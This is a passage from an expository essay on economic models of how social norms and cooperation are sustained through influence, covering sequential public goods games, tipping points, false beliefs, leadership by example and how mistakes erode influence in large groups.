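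These thresholds are high partly because the rule requires a contribution even from a player who has good reason to think she is last. The others can cooperate without her contribution. Suppose that m = 1, that the tenth player knows she is last, and that the others know only that they are not. The tenth player defects, but the other nine can still sustain cooperation if r is at least 2.22, compared with 2 when she knows no more about her position than the others do. Cooperation unravels completely when players throughout the line know their positions.

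### The prisoner's dilemma

The same reasoning applies when n players choose in turn and each player's single choice is used in a separate prisoner's dilemma with every other player. Gallice and Monzón set the payoffs at 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator loses l.

If a player sees m cooperators and cooperates, everyone cooperates, and she gets 1 from each of the n − 1 others. If she defects, she gets 1 + g from each person before her and nothing from those after her. She therefore cooperates if

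n − 1 ≥ (1 + g)(n + m − 1)/2, or equivalently g ≤ 1 − 2m/(n + m − 1).

Gallice and Monzón prove that the trigger rule is an equilibrium under this condition when m is at least 2. The condition does not include the loss l because a player who follows the rule never cooperates after seeing a defection, and never meets a defector as long as everyone else follows the rule too.

For ten players and m = 3, g can be at most 0.5. g must be below 1 in a group of any size, so a player must gain less than twice as much from exploiting a cooperator as from mutual cooperation. The favours that Bendor and Swistak describe do not meet this condition. Compared with mutual refusal, mutual help is worth 2 more to a player, and taking a favour without returning it is worth 4 more, so g is exactly 1. If taking without returning were worth only 3 more, g would be 0.5, and ten players who each saw three others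 could just sustain the exchange.

### When everyone learns of a defection

*A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (Nishihara 1997) had already shown that players who move in random order can cooperate if they have incomplete information about that order. Gallice and Monzón describe his game as one in which a planner tells everyone at once when somebody defects. *非協力探知型情報構造によるN人囚人のジレンマの解消* (Nishihara 2008, in Japanese) restates the game without a planner. Each player learns, when her turn comes, whether anyone before her has defected, but not how many people have acted.

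Some defections leave a trace that everyone can see. Nishihara, in *逐次手番をもつn人囚人のジレンマにおける協力の実現に対する情報構造の有効性* (also in Japanese), gives the example of villagers who may gather fallen branches for firewood but must not fell trees. Each household goes to the forest when its own stock runs low, so nobody knows the order in which they go. The villagers can't tell whether a neighbour has gathered branches, but they all notice a felled tree.

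His players cooperate unless they learn of a defection, for the same reason as Gallice and Monzón's. This requires the payoff from full cooperation to be at least the average payoff from defecting across all n positions. In the public goods game, that means r ≥ 2n/(n + 1), or 1.82 for ten players. The threshold is slightly below 2 because a player who has heard of no defection might be first. Gallice and Monzón's players can rule that out once they see someone else's action.

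The trigger rule is also more credible when everyone learns of a defection. A villager who finds a felled tree cannot persuade later villagers to cooperate by gathering branches, because they will find the tree too. She therefore has no reason to refrain from felling one herself, whatever the return from cooperation, and the rule does not need to include forgiveness. When players see only their immediate predecessors, a later contribution can hide an earlier defection, so Gallice and Monzón need separate arguments for samples of one (m = 1) and larger samples.

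Nishihara proves that no other arrangement of information can sustain full cooperation under weaker conditions, because everyone after a defector already defects, which is the worst possible response to her. If players also learn how many people have defected, some can free-ride without ending cooperation. In one such equilibrium, the first k players defect, everyone after them cooperates, and one further defection would end cooperation for good. An early player gains nothing by cooperating, because someone after her would then defect in her place. In the ten-player public goods game, the condition for k = 2 is r ≥ 2.22.

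### Which assumptions carry the result

The players' ignorance of the order matters more than its randomness. If a player could choose when to act and tell when everyone else had finished, she would wait and then defect. In the ten-player game with r = 2.5, this would earn her 2.25 instead of 1.50. A fundraiser with a public deadline gives donors this opportunity. The model better suits cases like the firewood, where each household's needs determine when it acts and nobody knows who has yet to act.

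The players also make no mistakes. Nishihara (1999), in *Stability of the cooperative equilibrium in N-person prisoners' dilemma with sequential moves*, shows that his equilibrium withstands slight mistakes if the payoff condition holds with some margin. It also withstands groups of players who agree to deviate together, unless they could trust one another to keep the agreement. But stability against mistakes means only that players still want to follow the rule when mistakes are extremely rare. A single mistaken defection still leads everyone afterwards to defect.

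Finally, each player has to be confident that the others follow the rule and expect it of one another, which is a demanding assumption even when everyone is willing to contribute. Suppose that m = 1 and that one player in ten contributes whatever she sees. These players reduce a contributor's direct influence from 1 to 0.9, because they would have contributed even if she had defected. With ten players, the lowest r at which contributing is worthwhile rises from 2 to 2.58, and with a hundred players it rises to 11. A player also can't tell from a series of contributions which kind of people she is among, because those who follow the trigger rule and those who always contribute behave identically until somebody defects.

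## Why cooperation and defection can both be equilibria

A player in Gallice and Monzón's game contributes because she is confident that later players will respond to what she does. She cannot get this confidence from the payoffs alone, because everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under the same payoffs.

### Influence exists only where people expect it

Suppose everyone in the ten-player game with r = 2.5 plans to defect whatever they see. A contributor would get back 0.25 of the 1 she pays, and nobody after her would act differently, so she does better to keep her money. This holds in every position and after any sequence of acts, even if everyone so far has contributed. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium among self-interested players at any r below n, and it also meets Kreps and Wilson's stricter criterion. It is sensible for observers to ignore a contribution, because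 nobody would respond to theirs either.

Direct influence is 0 in this equilibrium and 1 when everyone follows the trigger rule after seeing one act, although the same people see the same acts in both cases. To have influence, a player must be seen by observers who expect their own observers to respond.

Whether a player should contribute depends on how likely she thinks the others are to follow the trigger rule. Suppose that each player sees one earlier act, and that the first player thinks the others either all follow the rule or all defect regardless. If she contributes, she gains 1.50 if they follow the rule and loses 0.75 if they defect. If she defects, she gets 0 either way. She should therefore contribute if she thinks they are at least one-third likely to follow the rule. Now suppose she thinks each of the others independently either follows the rule or always defects. A single defector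 would end the chain of contributions, so she needs to think each person is about 77% likely to follow the rule. Cooperation can therefore require much less confidence when players form a belief about the group as a whole than when they guess about each member separately. This is one reason to expect widely known events to help determine which equilibrium a group reaches.

### Tipping points and partial cooperation

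Partial cooperation can also be stable, especially when people differ in how much cooperation they want to see before they join in. Suppose a hundred households decide each month whether to help clear a shared path, and everyone knows how many helped the month before.

| Number of households | When they help |
|---|---|
| 10 | Always |
| 30 | If at least 30 helped last month |
| 40 | If at least 50 helped last month |
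| 20 | Never |

If 10 households helped last month, the same 10 will help next month and every month after that. Totals of 40 and 80 also sustain themselves. Starting from 10, a one-month recruitment drive that brings out 15 more households has no lasting effect, because 25 households are too few to persuade any others. A drive that brings out 20 more raises the total to 30, and 40 households then help from the next month onwards. A drive that brings out 40 more raises the total to 50, and it settles at 80 after the drive ends.

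The middle level is an equilibrium only because no household's threshold lies between 31 and 49. If ten of the households that wait for 50 were willing to help at 40, the number helping would rise from 40 to 50 and then to 80. Two villages with nearly identical residents could therefore end up with very different levels of cooperation.

A single household usually has no influence here. If 80 households help and one stops, the other 79 continue. This makes the norm much sturdier than one based on the trigger rule, which a single mistake can destroy, but it also means that no household has a selfish reason to help, so those that do need some other motive.

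### Preferences that create thresholds

Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, derives such thresholds from what people care about. Besides her own payoff, each person in the model may dislike contributing when others do not (with weight α) and dislike keeping her money when others contribute (with weight β). She may also give weight κ to what she would receive if everyone acted as she does, which Alger calls a Kantian moral concern. In the public goods game, everyone would get r − 1 if all contributed and nothing if none did, so this concern favours contributing. If α + β is positive, a person contributes when the share of others who do so is at least

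[1 + α − r/n − κ(r − 1)]/(α + β).

In the ten-player game with r = 2.5, a person with α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and κ = 0.4 contributes when at least half of the others do. If κ is 0.7 instead, the formula gives a negative threshold, and she contributes even if nobody else does. If κ is 0.1, the threshold is above 1, and she never contributes.

General defection is an equilibrium in Alger's model only if nobody contributes unconditionally, and full contribution is one only if nobody refuses unconditionally. There may also be one or more equilibria in which some people contribute and others don't. Alger assumes that people expect others to repeat their last choice. If nobody contributes at first, cooperation starts with the unconditional contributors and grows until it reaches the equilibrium with the fewest contributors. A better equilibrium may exist, but the group will not reach it unless something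 else raises contributions.

Alger also applies the model to 95 people whose preferences she and a colleague had estimated in an earlier experiment. Each contribution costs 1 and benefits every member equally.

| Benefit to each person | Return from contributions (r) | Contributors out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.75 | 14 |
| 0.075 | 7.1 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 9.5 | 60 |
| 0.15 | 14.25 | 68 |

Each row has only one equilibrium because relatively few of these people were conditional contributors. Moral and social preferences can produce multiple equilibria, but this sample gives no sign that they are common. Behaviour can also fall far short of moral opinion. Only 14 of the 95 people contribute when the benefit is 0.05, although by the model's moral test all of them think contributing is right.

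Alger's contributors do not try to influence anyone. But a person who knew that some of their observers had thresholds might contribute in order to influence them, and Alger notes that "far-sighted free-riders" may do this in the early rounds of experiments.

### Norms that start from a false belief

A false belief can have the same effect as a recruitment drive. If 10 households cleared the path but everyone believes that 50 did, 80 will help next month. The true number of helpers will then be high enough to keep them helping.

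Morsky and Akçay (2021), in *False beliefs can bootstrap cooperative communities through social norms*, study this process in a community that people can join and leave. Members enjoy a "warm glow" from cooperating or feel guilty if they don't, and each has a threshold, which is the share of members they must believe are cooperating before they will cooperate too. In the main example, thresholds average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If all members know the true share, cooperation eventually settles below 1% or above 99%, depending on whether it starts below or above 50%.

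Newcomers, however, arrive believing that about 99% of members cooperate, so nearly all newcomers cooperate too. They gradually learn how many members actually cooperate, and disappointed members leave. Both happen faster when the gap between expectation and reality is larger. The faster members leave relative to how fast newcomers learn, the larger the share of members who are naive, meaning they still hold the newcomers' belief. With the thresholds above, low cooperation stops being an equilibrium once about 17% of members are naive. Their cooperation persuades some informed members to cooperate, and those members persuade others, until almost everyone cooperates. The newcomers' belief is then true, so nobody has a reason to leave.

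If thresholds average 70% instead, an informed community would settle at low cooperation. High cooperation then depends on a steady supply of newcomers who have not yet learned the truth. The community may also repeatedly grow, disappoint its members and shrink, or it may collapse. Heavy recruitment at the start can establish a community that later survives on recruitment too slow to have started it.

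Morsky and Akçay's main illustration is Morpheus, a file-sharing program that displayed the total numbers of users and shared files. The totals made users look generous, though most shared relatively little. Another program, Gnutella, let users share only with others who shared. This gave people an incentive to contribute but also revealed how many did not, and it produced no clear increase in sharing. These cases fit the model, but they do not separate the effect of beliefs from other differences between the programs.

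Accurate information might start the same process without deception, since people in the survey of 125 countries described earlier underestimated how willing others were to cooperate. But it could also backfire. Alger points out that contributors may overestimate how many others contribute while non-contributors underestimate it. Correcting everyone's beliefs would then encourage some non-contributors to start contributing and some contributors to stop.

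### How history and prominent people shape expectations

*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) explains how people might come to share an expectation without anyone misleading them. In its basic model, each generation consists of one person, who interacts with the person before her and the person after her. She chooses once whether to cooperate, and her choice applies to both interactions. If she cooperates, she gains G for each of the two who also cooperates and loses L for each who does not. If she does not cooperate, she gets 0 whatever they do.

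She sees an unreliable signal of what the previous person did. She knows nothing else about the past, except that now and then a prominent person comes along whose act all later generations see clearly. A few people always cooperate, and equally many never do. Everyone else cooperates if

(1 − v)P + vF ≥ L/(L + G),

where P is the probability that the previous person cooperated, F is the probability that the next person will cooperate if she does, and v is the weight she gives to her dealings with the next person.

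Suppose L = 2 and G = 1, so the left side must be at least 0.67. Also suppose she cares equally about both dealings, 10% of people always cooperate, 10% never do, and the strongest signals are three times as likely after one choice as after the other.

If the last prominent person cooperated, she expects that everyone since then has cooperated, except those who never do. The worst possible signal lowers P from 0.9 to 0.75. F is still 0.9, so the average of P and F is 0.825, and she cooperates. If the last prominent person refused, P starts at 0.1, and the best possible signal raises it only to 0.25. Even if F were 0.9, the average would be 0.575, so she refuses. So the same people with the same payoffs follow whichever example the last prominent person set, whatever private signals they receive.

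History has less influence when signals are more accurate. If the strongest signals were 27 times as likely after one choice as after the other, the worst would lower P from 0.9 to 0.25, and she would refuse even after a prominent person had cooperated. Cooperation then tends to erode. The first person after the prominent one knows that her predecessor cooperated. The second worries that the first was someone who never cooperates. The third has the same worry, and also worries that the second refused because of a bad signal. Each person also expects her successor to be more suspicious of her. The rate of cooperation falls towards a steady level, which is another form of partial cooperation. After a prominent refusal, the rate can rise gradually in the same way.

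History matters less to people who care mainly about the next generation. With v = 0.8, the prospect of a cooperative successor contributes 0.72 to the left side, which is enough on its own. Everyone except those who never cooperate can then cooperate, even right after a prominent refusal.

A prominent person can sometimes end a norm of refusal deliberately. Suppose ordinary people all refuse, but L is only 1.2, which lowers the required average to 0.55. If a prominent person cooperates, the next person will see it and know that everyone later will see it too, so F is 0.9. She therefore needs P to be about 0.19. A signal twice as likely after cooperation as after refusal would raise P from 0.1 to almost that level. An ordinary person with the same signal would refuse, because her successor might well mistake her cooperation for refusal. With L = 2, even a prominent person would not try to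 change the norm unless she was one of the few who always cooperate.

An act is less effective if only the next person sees it, because she has more reason to follow a good example if she expects her own successor to know about that example too. Acemoglu and Jackson find that an act becomes more worthwhile if the next person sees it only dimly but all later generations see it clearly. Their best-known example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long a symbol of apartheid, when he presented the team with the 1995 World Cup. The example illustrates the idea but does not test the model, because many other things were changing in South Africa at the time.

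### What carries over to a social dilemma

In this basic model, a person who expects others to cooperate wants to cooperate too, so she only has to trust them. In a social dilemma, by contrast, she could do better by exploiting them.

Acemoglu and Jackson briefly consider this case by letting a person who refuses a cooperator gain T, which is more than G. Cooperating whatever the signal is then no longer an equilibrium, because a person whose successor will cooperate anyway does better by refusing. But if signals are accurate enough and people care enough about the next generation, cooperating after good signals can be an equilibrium. Everyone refusing can also be an equilibrium. People now cooperate to influence the next person, as in Gallice and Monzón's game, but here the generations never end, so nobody is last and people do not need to be uncertain about their positions.

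In a simplified version, everyone sees the previous act perfectly, nobody is committed to either choice, and G = 1, L = 2 and T = 2. After seeing cooperation, a person gets 1 by cooperating and 2(1 − v) by refusing, so she cooperates if v is at least 1/2. After seeing a refusal, she gets v − 2(1 − v) by cooperating and 0 by refusing, so she refuses if v is at most 2/3. She is therefore willing to follow both halves of the trigger rule when v is between 1/2 and 2/3.

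In general, some value of v works only if T − G is no greater than L, meaning that a player gains no more by exploiting a cooperator than she would lose by being exploited. Acemoglu and Jackson give the same condition for extending their other results to a social dilemma. The exchange of favours described by Bendor and Swistak does not meet this condition, because a player gains 2 by taking a favour without returning it but loses only 1 by giving a favour that is not returned. Anyone patient enough to return a favour would also prefer to do a favour after a refusal, to win over the next person, so the threat to refuse is not credible.

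### What a theory with two outcomes can predict

If both cooperation and defection are equilibria, the theory may seem to fit any outcome. Acemoglu and Jackson raise this objection themselves in VoxEU's *How cooperation evolves*, writing that matching different norms to different equilibria gives little insight into why a norm arises in one society and not another, or how a society escapes a bad norm.

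The theory rules out contributions by self-interested players when the return is below Gallice and Monzón's threshold, whatever the players expect of one another. Where both outcomes are possible, groups with the same payoffs but different histories should behave differently, and a temporary push should have a lasting effect only if it moves the group past a tipping point. A public announcement should also change more behaviour than the same information given privately to each person. None of these three predictions would hold if payoffs alone determined behaviour.

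Adding details about history and information makes the predictions sharper. Acemoglu and Jackson can predict when cooperation will persist and when it will erode, partly because they concentrate on the most cooperative equilibrium. They say similar results hold for the least cooperative one, but they do not explain why a society would be in one rather than the other when the two differ.

Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr avoid the problem of multiple equilibria with a model that has only one. Suppose people care equally about doing the right thing and fitting in, and the right amount of some behaviour, such as wearing masks, rises by 6 units. Each person's private information about the change is noisy enough that she discounts it by half. On average, people think the right amount has risen by 3 units, raise their own behaviour by 2, and expect others to have raised theirs by only 1. Researchers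 could check this ordering with a survey. But nobody has any influence in this model, so it cannot explain cooperation that depends on influence.

The most useful evidence for a theory of influence would be measurements of people's thresholds and expectations taken before their behaviour changes. Without them, it is too easy to decide afterwards that a group must have passed a tipping point.

### Useless and harmful norms

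The other objection is that the same process could sustain norms that do no good. Acemoglu and Jackson apply their model to police corruption. Suppose an officer can collect 10 in bribes if her partner is also corrupt but only 5 if her partner is honest, and the expected penalty is 7. Corruption then earns her 3 with a corrupt partner and loses her 2 with an honest one, while honesty earns 0. Each officer wants to do what her partner does, so corruption takes the place of cooperation in the model, and a well-known scandal can persuade later officers that their partners will be corrupt. Morsky and Akçay similarly note that students who overestimate how much others binge-drink drink more themselves.

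Alger considers costly acts that would leave everyone worse off if everyone did them. In her model, nobody performs such an act unconditionally, and it is always an equilibrium for everyone to abstain. But people who strongly dislike sacrificing less than others may all perform the act if others do. This would hardly ever happen among the 95 people with estimated preferences. If they all performed a costly act and then learned that it was wasteful, only three would continue, and those three would soon stop too. The model also assumes that nobody's dislike of sacrificing less than others outweighs the cost of the act itself, so a practice that people know has no benefit cannot persist in the model. Female genital cutting, one of Alger's examples, fits the model only if people believe that it does some good.

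These examples rely on a wish to match others or to share their sacrifices. A self-interested person who cooperates for the sake of influence is harder to draw into a useless norm, because she gains only from the later acts she brings about. If those acts harm her, her influence is a reason to stop. In Gallice and Monzón's game, nobody contributes unless the group gets back at least twice what its members contribute.

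But cooperation can be an equilibrium even if it benefits only the people taking part. Ten builders who agree not to undercut one another may be in the same position as the ten contributors, each keeping the agreement so that the others will, while their customers lose more than the builders gain.

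## How influence is divided among people, and what large groups do to it

An observer can respond only so much to what she sees. If she copies the people around her, each extra person she watches weakens the effect of the others. This limits how much influence people can have on average, so it matters who gets the attention.

### A limit on average influence

Under the copying rule, each person sees m earlier acts and is more likely to cooperate by some amount s if all of them were cooperative than if none were. Changing one of the acts therefore changes her probability of cooperating by s/m. In a group of n people, n observers each see m acts, which makes nm sightings of n acts. Apart from the few people at either end of the line, m people see the average act, and its direct influence is

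m × s/m = s.

s is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. The number of watchers cancels out, which is why direct influence stayed at 0.5 in the earlier example when people saw twenty acts instead of five.

The limit also holds when people watch different numbers of acts or give some acts more weight. One person's responses to everything she sees add up to her own s, so average direct influence equals the average s. If everyone has the same s, average total influence in a long line is s/(1 − s), however unevenly people divide their attention. With s = 0.5, the average act changes one later act. The self-interested contributor in the hundred-player game needed a direct influence of 0.97, which the average person could reach only if everyone copied almost perfectly.

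The limit does not apply to the trigger rule, because one defection is enough to change an observer's decision completely. If she has seen five people contribute, replacing any one contribution with a defection would make her defect. Each of the five therefore has a direct influence of 1 on her, for a total of 5.

This works only while nearly everyone cooperates, because each of the five people she sees can influence her only if the other four have contributed. If each has contributed with probability q, independently of the others, average direct influence is 5q⁴.

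| Share who contribute | Average direct influence, trigger rule (m = 5) | Copying rule (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.28 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 1.01 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.5 |

With samples of five, the trigger rule gives people more influence than even perfect copying does when more than about two thirds of them contribute. When only half contribute, it gives them less influence than loose copying does.

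### When a tenth of the people get all the attention

People often decide whom to watch by seeing whom others watch. In ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026), Robin Watson of the University of Lincoln describes a snowball effect, in which each new follower makes a person more influential. Under the copying rule, other people lose as much influence as that person gains.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from any published model, shows what this can do to a norm. As in the earlier case, b = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.2, so a person's own act is worth −0.4 to her and each later act she brings about is worth 0.4. She so needs a total influence of 1. With s = 0.5 and equal attention, everyone has exactly that much.

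Now suppose everybody watches only the most visible tenth of the population. Each visible person gets ten times the average attention, which gives her a direct influence of 5 and a total influence of 10. Cooperating is worth −0.4 + 10 × 0.4 = 3.6 to her. Nobody watches the other nine tenths, so they have no influence, and each of them would lose 0.4 by cooperating.

The figure of 10 assumes that the hidden nine tenths of the population copy what they see. If they instead cooperate only when it is worthwhile to them, they will defect whatever the visible people do, and visible people can influence only one another. Each visible person then has a total influence of 1, as in a small community that shares its attention equally. This gives them just enough reason to keep cooperating, so the norm survives among the visible tenth of the population.

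A milder inequality can reduce cooperation more. Suppose people give half their attention to the visible tenth and half to everyone else. A hidden person's total influence is then 0.56, so she defects and stops responding to others. Visible people still give half their attention to hidden people, whose behaviour no longer changes. A visible person therefore has a direct influence of 0.25 and a total influence of 0.33, so she stops cooperating too.

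People who care somewhat more about others can tolerate some inequality. The table gives the smallest weight each kind of person can place on others' welfare and still cooperate, provided everyone keeps responding.

| Share of attention going to the visible tenth | Weight a visible person needs | Weight a hidden person needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (equal attention) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
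| 100% | 0.04 | 0.33 |

If everyone gave others' welfare a weight of 0.25, hidden people would still cooperate if they received half of the attention, but not if they received none. Without any attention, they would need another reason to follow the visible people's example. One possible reason is conformity. Huck and Rey-Biel (2006), in *Endogenous Leadership in Teams*, find that a leader who sets an example benefits the whole team when its members dislike differences in effort. Another possible reason is that the visible people know something the others don't.

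### Leaders who know more than their followers

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asks why rational people would follow a leader when they are free to ignore her and she has reasons to mislead them. Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, restates the model with three workers who share the proceeds of a project equally. Each unit of effort earns the project θ, and an effort of x costs the worker x²/2. A worker receives only a third of what her effort earns, so if everyone knows θ, each puts in θ/3, although the group would do best if each put in θ.

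Suppose only the leader knows θ. The others won't believe her if she announces that it is high, because she gets a third of whatever they produce and would like them to work hard even on a poor project. But they can learn from her effort, since working that hard on a poor project wouldn't be worth it for her. In equilibrium, she puts in 2θ/3, the others work out θ from this, and each of them puts in θ/3. Each extra unit of effort from her leads each follower to add half a unit, so together they add one. She works twice as hard as she would if everyone knew θ.

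The followers work no harder than if they had known θ from the start. Zhou shows that the group does better in a chain, where the second worker sees only the leader and the third sees only the second.

| Arrangement | Efforts (multiples of θ) | Total effort | Group's net gain (multiples of θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Both followers see the leader | 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
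| Chain | 0.73, 0.54, 0.33 | 1.60 | 1.14 |
| Best for the group | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

In the chain, the second worker also has someone to influence. She would lose that influence if the third worker could see the leader, because he would already know θ. The leader works harder too, because the second worker now responds more strongly to the leader's effort. Zhou proves that a chain is best for a team of any size and suggests that a charity should ask donors one after another without showing them the full history of donations. In Gallice and Monzón's model, it is also better to let each player see only one earlier act. A long chain seems fragile, though, because every worker must infer θ exactly from the effort before hers, and one misreading would mislead everyone further along.

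*Leadership based on asymmetric information* (2010) finds that followers in a large organisation are more likely to ignore a single leader, and that appointing several leaders, or one whose costs are high, can restore credibility. It is unclear how much of a real leader's influence comes from information, since the experiment in *Leadership in Teams* found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signalling.

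### Best's example-setting game

Hermalin's leader wants her followers to learn what she knows. The informed players in Best's game want to keep others ignorant.

Suppose the chief's son is the first of ten islanders to choose between a hotel and an eco-resort. Each hotel costs every islander 1, including its owner, and after paying that cost the owner still earns 5 more than she would from an eco-resort. If the son alone knows the payoffs, all nine others will copy him. A hotel would earn him 5 more but lead to nine other hotels, which would cost him 9, so he builds the eco-resort.

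Best then gives him a sister who knows just as much and inherits her land after half the islanders have chosen. Only four people choose after her. If they all copy her hotel, she loses 4 and is still ahead by 1, so she builds one. The last four copy her because they know her choice is at least as selfish as her brother's. The son can foresee that only the four people between him and his sister will follow his example, so he builds a hotel too. Everyone ends up 4 worse off than if all ten had built eco-resorts. Everyone, including the sister, would have been better off if she had known nothing.

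In the full model, each player is informed with probability q. Players see every earlier act and know which earlier players were informed. An informed player's followers are the players who act after them but before the next informed player. The player right after an informed one is therefore a follower with probability 1 − q, the one after that with probability (1 − q)², and so on. In an endless line of players, these probabilities add up to an average of (1 − q)/q followers for each informed player.

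If each defection costs everyone h, and defecting earns a player d more than cooperating, an informed player cooperates when she expects more than d/h followers. This is possible only if

q < h/(h + d).

With h = 1 and d = 5, as on the island, fewer than one player in six can be informed.

| Informed share (q) | Expected followers in an endless line | Players who must still be to come for an informed player to cooperate |
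|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 6 |
| 10% | 9 | 8 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 14 |
| 20% | 4 | She never cooperates |

At 10%, an informed player defects only if fewer than eight people remain. Everyone after her then defects too, because they all know which option is selfish. Best calls this the "Pandora Effect". At most eight people defect, however large the population is.

Having very few informed players also has a drawback, because more people choose before any informed player has acted. In a large population, the average number who do so is again (1 − q)/q. With 1% informed, about 99 people have to guess, and they may choose the worst option. Best gives conditions under which people do better on average when some players are informed than when all or none are.

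The uninformed players follow because they fear choosing badly, a reason the hidden nine tenths didn't have. Hermalin's followers do only what suits them once they know θ, but the uninformed players do what is best for the group. They do so only because better-informed people have kept them from learning how to profit at the group's expense. Best warns that people without the information should be sceptical of anyone who uses this argument to defend secrecy, since they cannot check whether the informed share their interests or know what they are doing.

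Best expects more cooperation in groups where a few people clearly know more and the rest are afraid to act alone, such as a large group of children with a few adults. Best also expects informed people to go out of their way to hide their misbehavior. For example, a manager might go to great lengths to shirk where her employees can't see her.

### Influencers, monitors and despots in a simulation

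Crabtree, Wren and colleagues (*Influential individuals can promote prosocial practices in heterogeneous societies*, 2024) compared influential individuals with mutual monitoring and despotic leadership. They simulated a population in which agents could pay one penny into a pool at each step. The program multiplied the pool (by 2 in the main runs) and divided it equally among all agents.

Some agents always contributed and some never did. Monitors contributed and paid half a penny to fine a defector, and the fine went into the pool. "Reluctant cooperators" defected until a monitor caught them. Agents who ran out of money died, and the program replaced them with cooperators or defectors, depending on which group held more wealth at the time. Each run lasted 500 steps, with fines starting at step 50. Crabtree and colleagues ran each combination of settings 50 times.

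The three forms of governance differed in what happened to reluctant cooperators.

| Form of governance | What was added |
|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | Nothing; reluctant cooperators could defect again after paying a fine |
| Despotic leadership | Reluctant cooperators never defected again after one fine |
| Local influence | If cooperators were richer on average than defectors, a randomly chosen defecting reluctant cooperator became an "influencer", who tried to persuade neighbours within a certain distance to cooperate |

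Cooperators eventually held more wealth than defectors under monitoring alone, despotic leadership and local influence. Leadership and influence both did better than monitoring alone. Influence did almost as well as leadership, but its results varied more. When influencers had a 50% chance of persuading each neighbour, reluctant defectors died out early but reappeared from time to time, whereas at 90% they did not return for long.

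This is weak evidence that influence can replace punishment, because monitors fined defectors in all three cases. Until the fines began, defectors did best. An influencer appeared only when cooperators were already richer, so influencers spread a strategy that fines had helped make profitable. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that punishing defection is "always key". Santa Fe Institute's *Influencing for the good of society* contrasts influencers with laws and penalties, which misleadingly implies that the influencers worked without them.

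Also, the influencers cooperate because doing so benefits them, not in order to influence others, and they persuade others by showing them this benefit. In the two games considered earlier, a contributor's example is worth copying for a different reason, which is that she gives up something she could have kept. The simulation therefore tests how well local persuasion spreads cooperation, but not whether the prospect of persuading others is enough to motivate it.

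### Where to start a new norm

*Well connected members of tight knit groups spread controversial ideas much more readily than influencers* (National Academy of Sciences, 2022) describes research that supports persuading these group members first, rather than the most visible people, when trying to establish a norm. The sociologist Damon Centola says that researchers can now identify which members of key small groups to contact in a large network to tip a norm.

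Thresholds are a likely explanation. Suppose people adopt a norm only after they have seen two acquaintances keep it. A celebrity with a thousand followers who don't know one another persuades none of them, because each has seen only one example. But if two people in a group of six friends keep the norm, the other four will adopt it. The norm can then spread to a neighbouring group if someone there knows at least two of the friends.

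Under the copying rule, the celebrity would be the better choice, because she would make each of a thousand people slightly more likely to cooperate. Choosing whom to persuade first therefore requires knowing how observers respond as well as who is watching whom.

### How mistakes erase influence

In Gallice and Monzón's model, players never make mistakes. Monzón (2019), in *Observational learning in large anonymous games*, shows that if players make even rare mistakes, no individual can change the overall level of cooperation in a large enough group. He gives everyone a small chance of choosing the wrong action, which has the same effect as if, with a small probability e, a coin flip decided for them.

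Suppose there are two copies of the same line of people, with the same coin flips, but Ann contributes in one and defects in the other. Each person sees only the act before her own and follows the trigger rule. The two copies differ until the first coin flip after Ann. The next person sees the result of that flip, which is the same in both copies, so Ann's choice makes no difference from then on.

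Each successor therefore passes on her example with probability 1 − e. Ann can expect to bring about at most 1/e contributions, including her own, and each is worth r/n to her. If n is greater than r/e, she can expect to get back less than she contributes, even with endless successors. When r = 3 and e = 1%, her influence lasts for about 100 acts, and self-interest cannot sustain contributions in a group of more than 300.

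The practical limit is lower, because many players have only a few people acting after them. The last column of the table gives the largest group in which a player would still gain by contributing at r = 3 if she has just seen a contribution and does not know her position.

| Chance that a coin flip replaces a choice (e) | Most contributions one player can expect to cause (1/e) | Upper limit on group size (r/e) | Practical limit |
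|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | about 1,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 | 160 |
| 5% | 20 | 60 | 33 |

If players see two or more earlier acts, influence lasts about twice as long while everyone is cooperating, which raises the upper limit at e = 1% from 300 to about 600. A mistaken defection still ends the run of contributions, but a single mistaken contribution no longer starts a new one. When players see two acts, it takes two mistaken contributions in a row, and the chance that the next two players both make that mistake is 1 in 40,000.

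Monzón's result holds for any common rule people follow, not just the trigger rule. As the group grows, the effect of one act fades geometrically, and the share who contribute settles at a level that no individual can change. Each player can then treat that share as given, just as a farmer choosing between corn and soybeans ignores her own effect on the total harvest. A self-interested player who takes the others' contributions as given will keep her money. Monzón uses Gallice and Monzón's game, with r = 3, as his example of an outcome that is possible only without mistakes.

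He keeps the chance of a mistake fixed as the group grows, so the objection is much weaker for small groups. Ten players who each make a random choice 1% of the time are well below the limit. But a real chain may break far more often than that, because anyone who ignores what she has seen breaks it, as a random choice does. In the Zurich experiment, 13 of the 44 students gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. If 30% of people behave like this, a contributor can expect to produce at most about 3.3 contributions, including her own. At r = 3, self-interest would then be no reason to contribute in any group of more than about ten.

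Letting everyone learn of a defection, as with the felled tree in Nishihara's forest, does not help large groups cooperate. If each villager has a 0.5% chance of felling a tree by mistake, the chance that none of a thousand villagers does so is under 1%. So early villagers know that someone will probably end cooperation whatever they themselves do.

### When influence survives in a large group

Monzón's players are anonymous, and each is visible mainly to the people who come soon after her. A leader whom everyone watches can influence the whole group. If her contribution makes each of the others 50 percentage points more likely to contribute, it adds about n/2 contributions, each worth r/n to her. She gets back about r/2, or 1.50 at r = 3, whether the group has a hundred members or a million. The prominent people in Acemoglu and Jackson's model have the same advantage, since all later generations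 can see what they did.

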